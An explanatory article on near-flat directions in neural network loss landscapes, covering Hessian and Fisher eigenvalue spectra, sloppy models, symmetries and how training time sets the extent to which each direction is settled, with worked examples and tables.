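# Near-flat directions and finite training time in neural networks

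## What is a near-flat direction, and what is in dispute?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten possible labels. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, there are usually many ways to shift the weights, singly or in combination, that barely change how well the network fits those examples. These are called near-flat directions. Researchers disagree about what determines where a network ends up along them. The answer matters because a shift that barely changes the fit to the training examples can change what the network does on other kinds of input.

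### How training moves the weights

The training loss L(w) is the average error on the training examples, where w stands for all the weights. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) defines a language model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word or word-fragment that actually came next.

Gradient descent is the standard way to bring L down. The gradient ∇L(w) holds one number per weight: the slope of the loss as that weight changes and the others stay put. At every step the procedure moves each weight a little way against its slope:

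w ← w − η∇L(w)

The number η is the learning rate. Training time, t, is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give t = 100. In practice, computing the gradient over the whole dataset at each step takes too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step faster but somewhat noisy. Training usually starts from randomly drawn weights.

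### Curvature, and an example with two weights

The slope of the loss L gives the direction of descent, and the curvature is how quickly that slope changes. For a network with many weights, a matrix called the Hessian records the curvature. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. The Hessian's eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Moving the weights a small distance s from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½hs².

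Two weights are enough to see what follows from this. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two input features, x₁ and x₂, and suppose that the right answer is always zero. (That sounds like a silly task, but one can read w₁ and w₂ as distances from whatever the best values are.) Let the error be half the square of the prediction. In the training data the features average zero and are uncorrelated. The variance of x₁ is 1, and the variance of x₂ is some number ε. Averaging the error over the data then gives

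L = ½(w₁² + εw₂²)

The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and ε, so its eigenvectors lie along the two axes. The weights with loss below a small level c fill an ellipse with half-width √(2c) along w₁ and half-length √(2c/ε) along w₂. The ellipse is 1/√ε times as long as it is wide. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w₁ by 1 − η and w₂ by 1 − ηε. The table uses c = 0.005 and η = 0.1.

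| ε | Region with loss below 0.005 | Loss at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 | Share of w₂'s starting value left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a circle 0.2 across | 0.5 | practically none |
| one millionth | an ellipse 0.2 wide and 200 long | 0.0000005 | 99.99% |
| 0 | a strip 0.2 wide with no ends | 0 | 100% |

The w₁ axis is a stiff direction, meaning its curvature is high and the data constrain it tightly. When ε is one millionth, the w₂ axis is near-flat, or "sloppy". w₂ still has a best value, but the data constrain it so weakly that any value between −100 and 100 is acceptable. When ε is 0, the axis is exactly flat and w₂ has no best value.

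The words "stiff" and "sloppy" come from models in physics and biology. In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) computed Hessian eigenvalues for models of growth-factor signalling, dynamics within a receptor, and circadian rhythms. In all three, the eigenvalues spanned a factor of more than a million, which makes the ellipses over a thousand times as long as they are wide, much as in the middle row of the table. The signalling model had 48 parameters and 68 data points, so a shortage of data points does not fully explain the spread. When the same group fitted a plane to data, however, the eigenvalues were all roughly the same size.

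Neural networks have near-flat directions and exactly flat ones. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) note in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that the vast majority of Hessian eigenvalues in typical networks are close to zero, and that symmetries of layered architectures make many of them exactly zero. In the simplest such symmetry, one layer multiplies a signal by a and the next multiplies it by b. Only the product ab affects the output, so doubling a and halving b leaves every output unchanged.

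### The Fisher information matrix

Researchers often use the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. It measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights change. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to answer y on input x, and let g be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights, written as a column vector. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines the Fisher matrix as the average of ggᵀ over the inputs in the data and over answers drawn from the network's own probabilities, so computing it doesn't require the correct answers. A very small change of weights along a direction with eigenvalue zero leaves the predictions on those inputs unchanged.

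The Hessian and the Fisher matrix generally differ, though people often confuse them. The Hessian is the sum of two pieces. The first, the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, uses only first derivatives of the network's outputs and equals the Fisher matrix for the common losses. The second uses second derivatives of the outputs, weighted by how the loss changes with each output. For these losses, the Hessian therefore equals the Fisher matrix whenever the second piece is zero. This happens if the outputs are linear in the weights, as *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) explains. With squared errors, it also happens if the model fits its data perfectly, a case covered in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019). Even with noisy data, if the loss is averaged over unlimited data, the two matrices are equal at any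 weights where the model's probabilities are exactly the true ones.

The two-weight model is linear, so the Hessian and the Fisher matrix both have 1 and ε on the diagonal, if squared error is taken in the usual way to assume Gaussian noise of variance 1. In a network halfway through training, the two matrices can differ considerably. The Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, in directions where the loss curves downward, but the Fisher matrix never does.

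### Why the position along w₂ can matter

In the example with ε equal to one millionth, consider two trained models that differ only in w₂, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Their training losses differ by half a millionth, which is too little to notice. If both models then receive inputs from a different distribution, in which x₂ varies as much as x₁, the same calculation gives a loss of ½(w₁² + w₂²). The curvature along w₂ is now 1 instead of one millionth. Having w₂ = 1 therefore adds ½ to the loss, a million times more than it added on the training inputs, even though the weights haven't changed. The curvature was tiny in training because x₂ hardly varied in the training inputs.

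The same is true when ε is 0, provided the flatness comes from the data. If x₂ was always zero in training, the training loss is exactly flat in w₂, but w₂ can still cause errors on later inputs where x₂ is not zero. If the flatness comes from a symmetry, like the one with a and b, moving along the direction is harmless because the outputs stay the same on every possible input.

A shift in the data distribution can also change the best value of a weight. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) describes a linear model with two weights, one on a feature that predicts the answer in every setting and one on a spurious feature whose relation to the answer varies between settings. The spurious direction is flatter, and its best coefficient changes when the distribution shifts. The two curvatures differ by only a factor of 2.5, so the model illustrates the mechanism but can't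 be used to estimate the size of the effect in real networks.

For real networks, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the Hessian of the same trained image classifier on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the largest eigenvalue was about 203 on familiar data, 1,228 on pictures of similar but unseen kinds of object, and 3,417 on images such as digits and textures. For a network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, it rose less, from 702 to 1,171 and 1,972. The loss was therefore more sensitive to the weights on unfamiliar inputs, but these measures of overall curvature can't establish whether the extra curvature lies along directions that were near-flat in training.

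In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) took the gradient of a network's prediction on a test input with respect to the weights, and kept only the part lying in low-curvature directions of the training loss. The size of this part is the input's score. A high score means that a change to the weights could alter the prediction while barely affecting the training loss. They then trained twenty networks on the same data with different random seeds, and found that the score correlated with how much the networks disagreed, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.87 on four tabular datasets. The method requires choosing how many high-curvature directions to discard, and there is no natural cutoff. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) applies the same method and uses the smallest number at which the scores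 begin to settle, which was 12 in one example.

In another experiment, they trained networks to recognise an attribute of a face, such as "male", using only photographs in which it agreed with a second attribute, such as wearing eyeglasses. Across four such pairings, the error rate on new photographs was 1 to 6% where the attributes agreed and 90 to 98% where they disagreed. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the networks were relying almost entirely on the second attribute. Low curvature may be only part of the explanation, since the score flagged these failures moderately well when the label was "male" but only about as well as chance when it was "attractive".

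People who want to predict how an AI system will behave in unfamiliar situations face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Levine's example is an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The designers wanted it to fetch the coin, but it had learned to move right, and nobody could tell the difference until the coin was somewhere else. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue from such cases in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well in training yet compute their answers differently, so ordinary testing cannot give adequate assurance about systems in wide use. Levine writes that researchers currently find out how a network extrapolates by watching it.

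### Two accounts of what fixes the behaviour

On one account, a network's position along a near-flat direction largely reflects where it started, because training ends before the starting value is erased. The starting value decays exponentially at a rate equal to the curvature, so lower curvature means slower decay. In the middle row of the table, w₂ is still at its random starting value. The network's behavior on new inputs would then depend on its starting weights, on how early training changed them, and on when someone stopped the run. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) reports small networks in which certain changes to the starting weights remain almost unaltered after training. These changes have almost no effect on the network's behavior on familiar inputs, but a visible effect on inputs far from the training data. The stopping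 time can matter even in a linear model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) works out an example in which stopping early reduces the model's reliance on a feature that largely duplicates others, and this reduction accounts for a few percent of the excess loss.

The other account starts from exact degeneracy, where whole curves or surfaces of weights give the same predictions. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning, relates what a model learns to the volume of weights that achieve low loss. In the two-weight example, halving the allowed loss halves the area of the ellipse but shrinks the strip, cut off at some fixed length, by only 29%. As the allowed loss falls, exactly degenerate solutions therefore take up a growing share of the low-loss weights. The learning coefficient is the exponent that measures how fast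 the volume shrinks. On this view, the geometry determines which solutions are favoured, and the random starting weights matter much less. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most of the theory concerns Bayesian inference, and that SGD need not find the weights that are most probable under Bayesian inference. Current work such as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) connects the two by treating the neighbourhood of a network's weights, at each point of training, as a small Bayesian model. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to prefer degenerate solutions. He derives a candidate description of how an idealised noisy version would drift toward them, but does not prove that the process converges to it.

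The accounts disagree most about the difference between an ε of one millionth and an ε of zero. If w₂ is a leftover, the difference hardly matters, because training has barely moved it in either case. In the strict limit of singular learning theory it matters a great deal, because any ε above zero eventually gives an ordinary ellipse. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* criticises the theory on this point, arguing that exact degeneracy is so fragile that almost any small imperfection in the idealised loss destroys it. Its companion, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, accepts that measuring degeneracy at realistic amounts of data can be useful, but denies that exact singularities are the main source of degeneracy there.

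## Are the low-curvature directions exactly flat or only nearly flat?

### Sloppy models in biology and physics

Biologists and physicists met this question in models with a few dozen parameters, where one can compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian. *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* (Waterfall, Casey and colleagues, 2006) compared several such spectra. From each direction to the next, the eigenvalue fell by a roughly constant factor. The range of over a million that Gutenkunst and colleagues reported was typical of models with more than eight parameters. The same pattern had already appeared in fourteen models from systems biology and three models of the forces between atoms.

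The eigenvalues can span a much wider range. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) studied a model of the three-cell circuit that generates a feeding rhythm in crabs. Its twenty parameters are the numbers of ion channels of each type. The eigenvalues spanned a factor of about 10¹⁰, again almost evenly, so some combinations of channels could vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the rhythm.

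Radioactive decay gives a case simple enough to work out by hand. Mix equal amounts of several radioactive elements and record the signal over time. It is a sum of exponentials, exp(−γ₁t) + exp(−γ₂t) + …, and the task is to recover the decay rates γ. If one takes the logarithms of the rates as parameters and spaces the data points evenly in the logarithm of time, the Hessian entry for elements i and j is proportional to γᵢγⱼ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)². For two elements whose rates have ratio r, the eigenvalues are proportional to

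¼ + r/(1 + r)² and ¼ − r/(1 + r)²

The larger eigenvalue corresponds to speeding up both decays together, and the smaller one to speeding up one while slowing the other. If one element decays twice as fast as the other, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 17. If the rates differ by only 10%, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 881, because slowing one decay almost cancels the effect of speeding up the other.

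For twelve common radioactive elements, Waterfall and colleagues found that neighbouring eigenvalues were nearly a factor of ten apart and that the largest was 10¹⁰ times the smallest. Their model and parameters were correct and their data were complete, so neither a bad model nor missing data can explain the spread.

Their general explanation assumes that the parameters play interchangeable roles and have similar values, so parameter j equals a common value plus a small deviation δⱼ. Swapping two parameters doesn't change the output, so the output depends on the deviations only through their sum, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes, and so on. The derivative of the k-th of these sums with respect to parameter j is kδⱼᵏ⁻¹. The matrix of the model's derivatives therefore has as a factor a Vandermonde matrix, whose rows have entries 1, δⱼ, δⱼ² and so on. If the deviations are of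 size δ, each row is smaller than the one above it by a factor of about δ. At a perfect fit, the Hessian is the derivative matrix multiplied by its transpose, so its m-th largest eigenvalue scales like δ²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾. With deviations of about 0.1, each eigenvalue is about 100 times smaller than the one before it.

The step from small rows to small eigenvalues relies on a conjecture about matrices, which Waterfall and colleagues supported with perturbation theory and numerical tests but did not prove. The parameters in real models are also not perfectly interchangeable. The researchers suppose that these models contain several groups of parameters, and that parameters in the same group can stand in for one another.

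### Does sloppiness depend on the choice of parameters?

Sloppiness depends to a large extent on how the model is parametrized. Waterfall and colleagues give the standard example of fitting a polynomial to data between 0 and 1. If the parameters are the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on, the Hessian is extremely sloppy, because the higher powers of x all have roughly the same shape on that interval. If the same polynomial is written as a combination of suitably shifted Legendre polynomials, which have quite distinct shapes, the Hessian is the identity matrix and every direction is equally stiff, even though the set of available curves is the same. Sloppiness also depends on the choice of experiment. If someone studying a mixture of radioactive elements could isolate each one, they could measure its decay rate directly, and the sloppiness would go away.

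With enough data, a parameter can also be determined along a direction whose eigenvalue is tiny but not zero. With n independent measurements, the statistical error along a direction of curvature h falls as 1/√(nh), so a direction with a millionth of the curvature needs a million times as many measurements for the same precision. Collecting that many is usually impractical, but no amount of the same kind of data would determine a parameter along an exactly flat direction.

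Waterfall and colleagues answer that a suitable change of parameters is rarely available in nonlinear models. The change would itself have to be nonlinear, it might not be single-valued, and the original parameters are often the ones with scientific meaning, such as the rate constants of chemical reactions. A more direct answer for neural networks is that gradient descent takes its steps in the weights as the programmer set them up, so the curvature in those coordinates governs the speed of training, even if other coordinates would give a different curvature.

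Exact flatness, unlike near-flatness, does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A smooth, invertible change of parameters can turn a Fisher eigenvalue of one millionth into 1, but it cannot change how many eigenvalues are zero.

Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that the Hessian describes only the quadratic part of the loss. Along a sloppy direction, this part is so small that higher-order terms provide most of the constraint once the parameters move any distance. In their growth-factor model, the quadratic approximation greatly overestimated the uncertainty of a prediction. Even an eigenvalue of exactly zero doesn't prove that a direction is flat. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0 but still rises on both sides.

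Loosely constrained parameters also don't always make predictions uncertain. Mao and colleagues note that sloppy models often predict well under new conditions, such as drug regimens very different from those used to fit them. Presumably predictions under the new conditions depend mostly on the same stiff parameter combinations as predictions under the old ones. This isn't true in the two-weight example once x₂ starts to vary.

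### Spectra of neural networks

The Hessian of a network with 100 million weights has 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. Researchers instead multiply the Hessian by vectors, which doesn't require constructing the full matrix. The usual procedure, the Lanczos method, starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, and estimates the spectrum from the results. It finds the eigenvalues at the extremes of the spectrum first and, with more steps, finds ones closer to zero.

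Broadly, the Hessian has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. In *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, Arjevani and Field (2020) proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs and k hidden neurons. At certain minima, all but order d of the dk eigenvalues concentrate near zero. (In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron passes on a positive signal unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.) *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) reported that the eigenvalues of trained networks roughly follow a power law. According to *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026), Tang and colleagues later found power-law decay in both image networks and language models.

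Bauer and colleagues trained ResNet20, a twenty-layer image network with about 270,000 weights, until it classified every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly, and then estimated the spectrum of its Fisher matrix. About one eigenvalue per class was large. Below these, the density of eigenvalues at a value h was close to 1/h, with no obvious lower limit. A density of 1/h puts as many eigenvalues between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. The sloppy models have the same even logarithmic spacing, but here it extends across thousands of directions.

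However, they estimated the matrix from 1,500 samples, and with ten classes the estimate has at most 15,000 non-zero eigenvalues. The other 255,000 come out as zero whatever their true values are. The estimate stabilized quickly as they added samples, which supports the shape of the part they could measure but doesn't show how many of the remaining eigenvalues are really zero.

For language models, the most detailed measurement comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer, the standard type of language model, on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The model has 168 million weights, including the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors. They took 1,200 Lanczos steps, compared with 10 to 20 in earlier work on large language models, and could resolve eigenvalues up to about 1.5 million times smaller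 than the largest.

Except with very large batches, the spectrum had a head of roughly 8,192 eigenvalues, the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and these mostly belonged to the output layer. A power-law tail followed, in which the i-th largest eigenvalue was proportional to about i⁻⁰·⁹⁶ for the Gauss-Newton matrix and i⁻⁰·⁶⁵ for the full Hessian. The spectra changed little in the second half of training, and the tail's eigenvectors were spread over all layer types in proportion to their size.

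The language model's directions crowd toward zero much more heavily than ResNet20's. With an exponent of 0.96, each tenfold drop in curvature adds about 11 times as many directions as the previous one, and with an exponent of 0.65, about 35 times as many. With ResNet20's density of 1/h, each drop adds the same number. The two studies differ in data, architecture and estimation method, so it is hard to say what causes the difference.

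The transformer result also bears on the objection about coordinates. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradient, which amounts to rescaling the weights. Meterez and colleagues computed the spectrum with and without this rescaling. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, the tail had the same shape in both cases, so this common change of coordinates does not remove the sloppiness.

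Measurements on much bigger models resolve very little of the tail. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, and *HessFormer* (2025) did the same for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion. Both stopped at about ten Lanczos steps. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so ten steps resolve them down to about 1/100.

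### Directions that must be exactly flat

Some directions can be shown to have zero curvature without measuring it. One reason is symmetry, as with the weights a and b. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged, so each hidden neuron contributes one exactly flat direction. In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and ten outputs, for a total of 410,880 weights. This network has 256 such directions. It has another 128 because the predicted probabilities depend only on differences between outputs, so adding the same numbers to the weights of all ten outputs doesn't change them. The total is 384, less than 0.1%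 of the number of weights. Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer also leaves the outputs unchanged, but it gives no flat direction because the weights jump to new values instead of changing continuously.

A symmetry guarantees a zero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix everywhere, but guarantees a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian only where the gradient vanishes. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer, a and b, and loss ½(ab − 1)² has constant loss along any curve on which ab is constant. At the minimum a = b = 1, the curvature along the tangent to that curve is 0. At a = b = 2, the curvature along the tangent is −3, because a straight step leaves the curve and the loss has a slope there. The Hessian can therefore have nonzero curvature along a symmetry direction when training is unfinished.

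The other reason is that there can be fewer constraints than weights. A classifier with C classes gives C − 1 independent probabilities per example, since they must add up to 1, so it gives n(C − 1) numbers on n training examples. A matrix with n(C − 1) rows and p columns, one per weight, describes how these numbers respond to a tiny change in the weights. If p is larger than n(C − 1), at least p − n(C − 1) independent directions leave all the numbers unchanged to first order. The Fisher matrix has zero eigenvalues along these directions, and so does the Hessian at a perfect fit. If the constraints are also independent of one another, the perfect fits form a curved surface with p − n(C − 1) dimensions, and the training loss is exactly constant along it.

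CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, which gives at most 450,000 constraints. The table compares this with the sizes of several networks.

| Network | Weights | Constraints, at most | Directions that the count forces to be flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 | 11,000,000 | 450,000 | at least 10,550,000 |
| The CIFAR-10 network of Kühn and Rosenow | 410,880 | 450,000 | none |
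| The ResNet20 of Bauer and colleagues | about 270,000 | 450,000 | none |
| The transformer of Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | about 25 trillion | none |

In the first network, 96% of the directions must have zero curvature on the training set. ResNet20 has fewer weights than constraints, even though it has more than five times as many weights as there are training images. Each of the transformer's 3 billion tokens comes with 8,191 independent probabilities, which gives nearly 150,000 constraints per weight. Even one constraint per token would give 18 per weight. Counting constraints therefore doesn't show that the transformer must have exactly flat directions, but it doesn't rule them out either, because many constraints may repeat one another.

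Removing exact redundancy does not necessarily remove sloppiness. In a linear recurrent network of 100 neurons, Bauer and colleagues varied all 10,000 connections. About 9,900 combinations were redundant because other weights could compensate for them. The remaining 100 eigenvalues still spanned about five orders of magnitude.

### Symmetries that a nonlinearity breaks slightly

Even when the parameter count does not force any eigenvalues to be exactly zero, most of them are tiny. Kühn and Rosenow attribute this to symmetries that would be exact if the network were linear.

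Without a nonlinearity, a two-layer network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. Inserting any invertible matrix M and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged, because W₂M⁻¹MW₁ = W₂W₁. With N inputs, N hidden neurons and C outputs, M has N² entries, so N² directions are exactly flat and only the remaining NC have curvature. In the paper's small example, N is 20 and C is 3, so 400 of the 460 directions are flat.

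They then increased the nonlinearity gradually. Each hidden neuron passes positive signals unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − q, so the network is linear at q = 0 and a ReLU network at q = 1. A teacher network with the same weights supplied the correct answers, so the loss was zero and the Hessian equalled the Fisher matrix.

As q grows, the zero eigenvalues rise more slowly than the matrix as a whole, which changes in proportion to q. The Fisher matrix consists of products of two gradients. Along a symmetry direction the linear network's gradient is zero, so the altered network's gradient is of order q and the curvature is of order q². Nearly all the computed eigenvalues followed q² up to q = 1. Of the 400 that started at zero, 20 stayed there because the rescaling symmetries survive, 3 grew large and joined the original 60, and the other 377 became small but nonzero.

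"Slightly" needs some qualification, because a ReLU network is not a small perturbation of a linear one. In this two-layer example, the Fisher matrix is exactly (1 − q/2)² times the linear network's matrix plus (q/2)² times the matrix of a network whose hidden neurons take absolute values. At q = 1, the ReLU case, both factors are ¼. The 377 eigenvalues are small because the absolute-value part has little curvature in those directions, and only a small gap separates them from the large ones. The mechanism explains which directions have low curvature, but it doesn't by itself explain curvatures a million times smaller than the largest.

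Kühn and Rosenow compared directions in the trained CIFAR-10 network with those in a copy without the ReLUs. They had first rescaled the inputs so that 100 combinations of pixels had equal variance and the rest had much less. With these inputs, the linear copy has 100 × 9 = 900 directions with substantial curvature and 409,980 with little or none. Of the latter, 383,232 come from symmetries and 26,748 from low-variance inputs.

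The comparison used the top 5,000 eigenvectors of the real network's Hessian. Apart from nine outliers, the first 900 had almost no overlap with the copy's 409,980 flat directions, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 99.8%. Later eigenvectors lay almost entirely among the flat directions. Together, the 5,000 eigenvectors accounted for 95% of the copy's 900 curved directions, leaving only 5% for the other 400,000 or so.

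This is good evidence about where the low-curvature directions point, but much weaker evidence about how small their eigenvalues are, because Kühn and Rosenow computed only the top 5,000 eigenvalues. In a three-layer version of the teacher example, the q² rule held only approximately near q = 1, and with the original pixel variances, the sharp boundary at 900 blurred. They found a similar pattern in a small convolutional network, where the edges of the input, rather than the nonlinearity, break the symmetry. They also expect it in the fully connected layers of transformers, but have not shown it there.

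### The part played by the data

As in the two-weight example, the Hessian of any linear model with squared error is the covariance matrix of its inputs. Fitting a plane was not sloppy in the comparisons by Waterfall and colleagues because their data points varied by similar amounts in every direction. Real data vary much more in some directions than in others. Mao and colleagues computed the correlation spectra of CIFAR-10 pixels, word sequences from Wikipedia, and recordings of birds. In all three, the eigenvalues were spaced nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale over a very large range, so fitting a plane to data like these would be sloppy too.

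For deep networks the connection is less direct. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the spectrum of the input correlations was closely related to the spectra of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix. But they also show that Fisher eigenvalues can shrink geometrically without sloppy inputs. This can happen in a model of a single input x that can only produce functions whose successive Taylor coefficients shrink geometrically.

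The amount of low curvature depends partly on what the network has to learn, as well as on the inputs and the architecture. Bauer and colleagues trained the same ResNet20 on the same pictures with randomly permuted labels, and it still reached a perfect fit. With the true labels, training had moved eigenvalues from the middle of the spectrum into the tail of small ones, and the 1/h shape had appeared in the process. With the shuffled labels, the number of moderate and large eigenvalues grew, while the number of the smallest fell. Presumably fitting random labels takes more independent combinations of weights, because the network has to memorise the labels one by one.

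### What finite precision leaves open

No numerical measurement can show that an eigenvalue is exactly zero. Granziol and Juarev computed Hessian-vector products by comparing gradients at two nearby points. They estimated the typical error at about 10⁻⁵ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training language models. Rounding also makes successive Lanczos vectors stop being perpendicular, which produces spurious copies of eigenvalues, known as ghost eigenvalues.

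Meterez and colleagues avoided the ghosts by storing all 1,200 vectors and repeatedly making them perpendicular again, which took about 750 gigabytes for each saved version of the model. By the 1/m² rule, resolving eigenvalues a trillionth the size of the largest would take a million steps and some 600 terabytes, and rounding errors would probably exceed values that small anyway. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) instead sets a band around zero and excludes the eigenvalues inside it from its count of flat directions.

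Whether most low-curvature directions are exactly flat or only nearly flat depends on the network. In an image network with 11 million weights that fits CIFAR-10 perfectly, most are exactly flat on the training set, where at least 96% of all directions have zero curvature. Kühn and Rosenow computed the Hessian analytically for a small teacher example and found that 377 of the 397 low-curvature directions had curvature above zero.

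In language models, the low-curvature directions are plausibly only nearly flat, apart from those due to symmetries, but this is unproven. The tail that Meterez and colleagues compared across training runs extends to about the ten-millionth eigenvalue, leaving some 158 million directions beyond it. If the power law with exponent 0.96 continued to the end, the last eigenvalue would be only about 15 times smaller than the ten-millionth, and the only exact zeros would come from symmetries. But the power law may stop holding below the resolved range, where the Lanczos method cannot distinguish a large number of exact zeros from a large number of very small eigenvalues.

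## How long does training need to settle a direction of given curvature?

A direction with tiny curvature behaves like an exactly flat one until training has run long enough for the curvature to have a noticeable effect. For a quadratic loss, a short calculation gives this time.

### The settling law

Let λ be the curvature along one eigenvector of the Hessian and x the distance from the minimum along it. The loss in that direction is ½λx² and its slope is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. After k steps, a starting distance x₀ has shrunk to

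x = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ x₀ ≈ exp(−λt) x₀

where t = ηk is the training time. The approximation is good when ηλ is small, and it becomes exact for infinitely small steps, a limit known as gradient flow. Each eigenvector direction follows its own exponential, whatever happens in the others.

If w₀ is the starting value of the weight along this direction and w* is its best value, then the value at time t is

w = exp(−λt) w₀ + (1 − exp(−λt)) w*

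This is a weighted average of the weight's starting value and the value that best fits the data. The starting value makes up 99% of the average at λt = 0.01, 37% at λt = 1, and 1% at λt = 4.6. A direction therefore goes from nearly untouched to nearly settled as training time grows by a factor of about 460.

Belrose and Scherlis write the law for all directions as exp(−Ht) multiplied by the starting weights, where H is the Hessian and the minimum is at zero. If a direction has zero curvature, its factor is exp(0) = 1, so training leaves the starting value unchanged. Where the loss curves downward, the curvature λ is negative and the exponential grows, so two runs that start close together move apart. Belrose and Scherlis use this non-convexity to explain why training amplifies some differences between starting weights.

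The law also holds when the learning rate changes, provided t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, call this sum "intrinsic time". Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, tested it on language models with 124 and 300 million weights, trained by plain SGD. They lowered the learning rate in some runs and raised the batch size in others, so that the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets how much gradient noise enters per unit of intrinsic time, followed the same path in both. The loss curves differed when plotted against the number of steps, but nearly coincided when plotted against the summed learning rate. This is good evidence that the sum is the right measure of training time for the loss under SGD, though it doesn't test how fast any single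 direction settles.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tests the link between eigenvalues and training time more directly, using a network with one hidden layer of 8,192 ReLU neurons that learns to remove noise of size σ from data. In theory, the eigenvalues that govern how fast the network memorises individual training examples are proportional to σ, so memorisation time should be proportional to 1/σ. The measured time scaled this way, and it was also consistent with the prediction when the starting weights were chosen so that the network's internal features would change substantially during training.

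### The limit on the learning rate

The largest eigenvalue, λmax, limits how far raising the learning rate can speed up the slow directions. If ηλ exceeds 2 in some direction, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, and every step along that direction lands on the other side of the minimum, farther away than it started. The learning rate therefore has to stay below 2/λmax.

With a learning rate of η = 1/λmax, a direction with curvature λ has λt equal to the number of steps times λ/λmax. For a given number of steps, λt therefore depends only on the direction's curvature relative to the largest curvature.

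| Curvature relative to the largest | Share of the starting distance left after 10,000 steps | Steps until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| one hundredth | practically none | about 460 |
| one ten-thousandth | 37% | about 46,000 |
| one millionth | 99% | about 4.6 million |

Raising the learning rate to the limit only doubles t, and the remaining fractions in the last two rows would be 14% and 98%. In the transformer that Meterez and colleagues studied, more than 90% of the directions had relative curvatures below about one millionth, too small to resolve. If the quadratic law held throughout, 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent would barely move the network along these directions.

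The slow directions contribute little to the training loss, which is why nobody has to wait for them.

### Counting the settled directions

A convenient convention is to count a direction as settled once λt exceeds 1. This is lenient, since 37% of the starting value remains at that point, but a stricter threshold would only multiply the required time by a constant. The number of settled directions depends on how the eigenvalues are spaced. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1.

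If each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a constant factor, so that λᵢ = exp(−(i−1)c), the condition λᵢt > 1 gives about

1 + ln(t)/c

settled directions. This is the even logarithmic spacing of the sloppy models. If the eigenvalues follow a power law instead, λₖ = k⁻ᵃ, the number is about t^(1/a).

| Spectrum | Settled at t = 10,000 | Settled at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| exponential, c = 1 | 10 | 15 |
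| exponential, c = 0.1 | 93 | 139 |
| power law, a = 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| power law, a = 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

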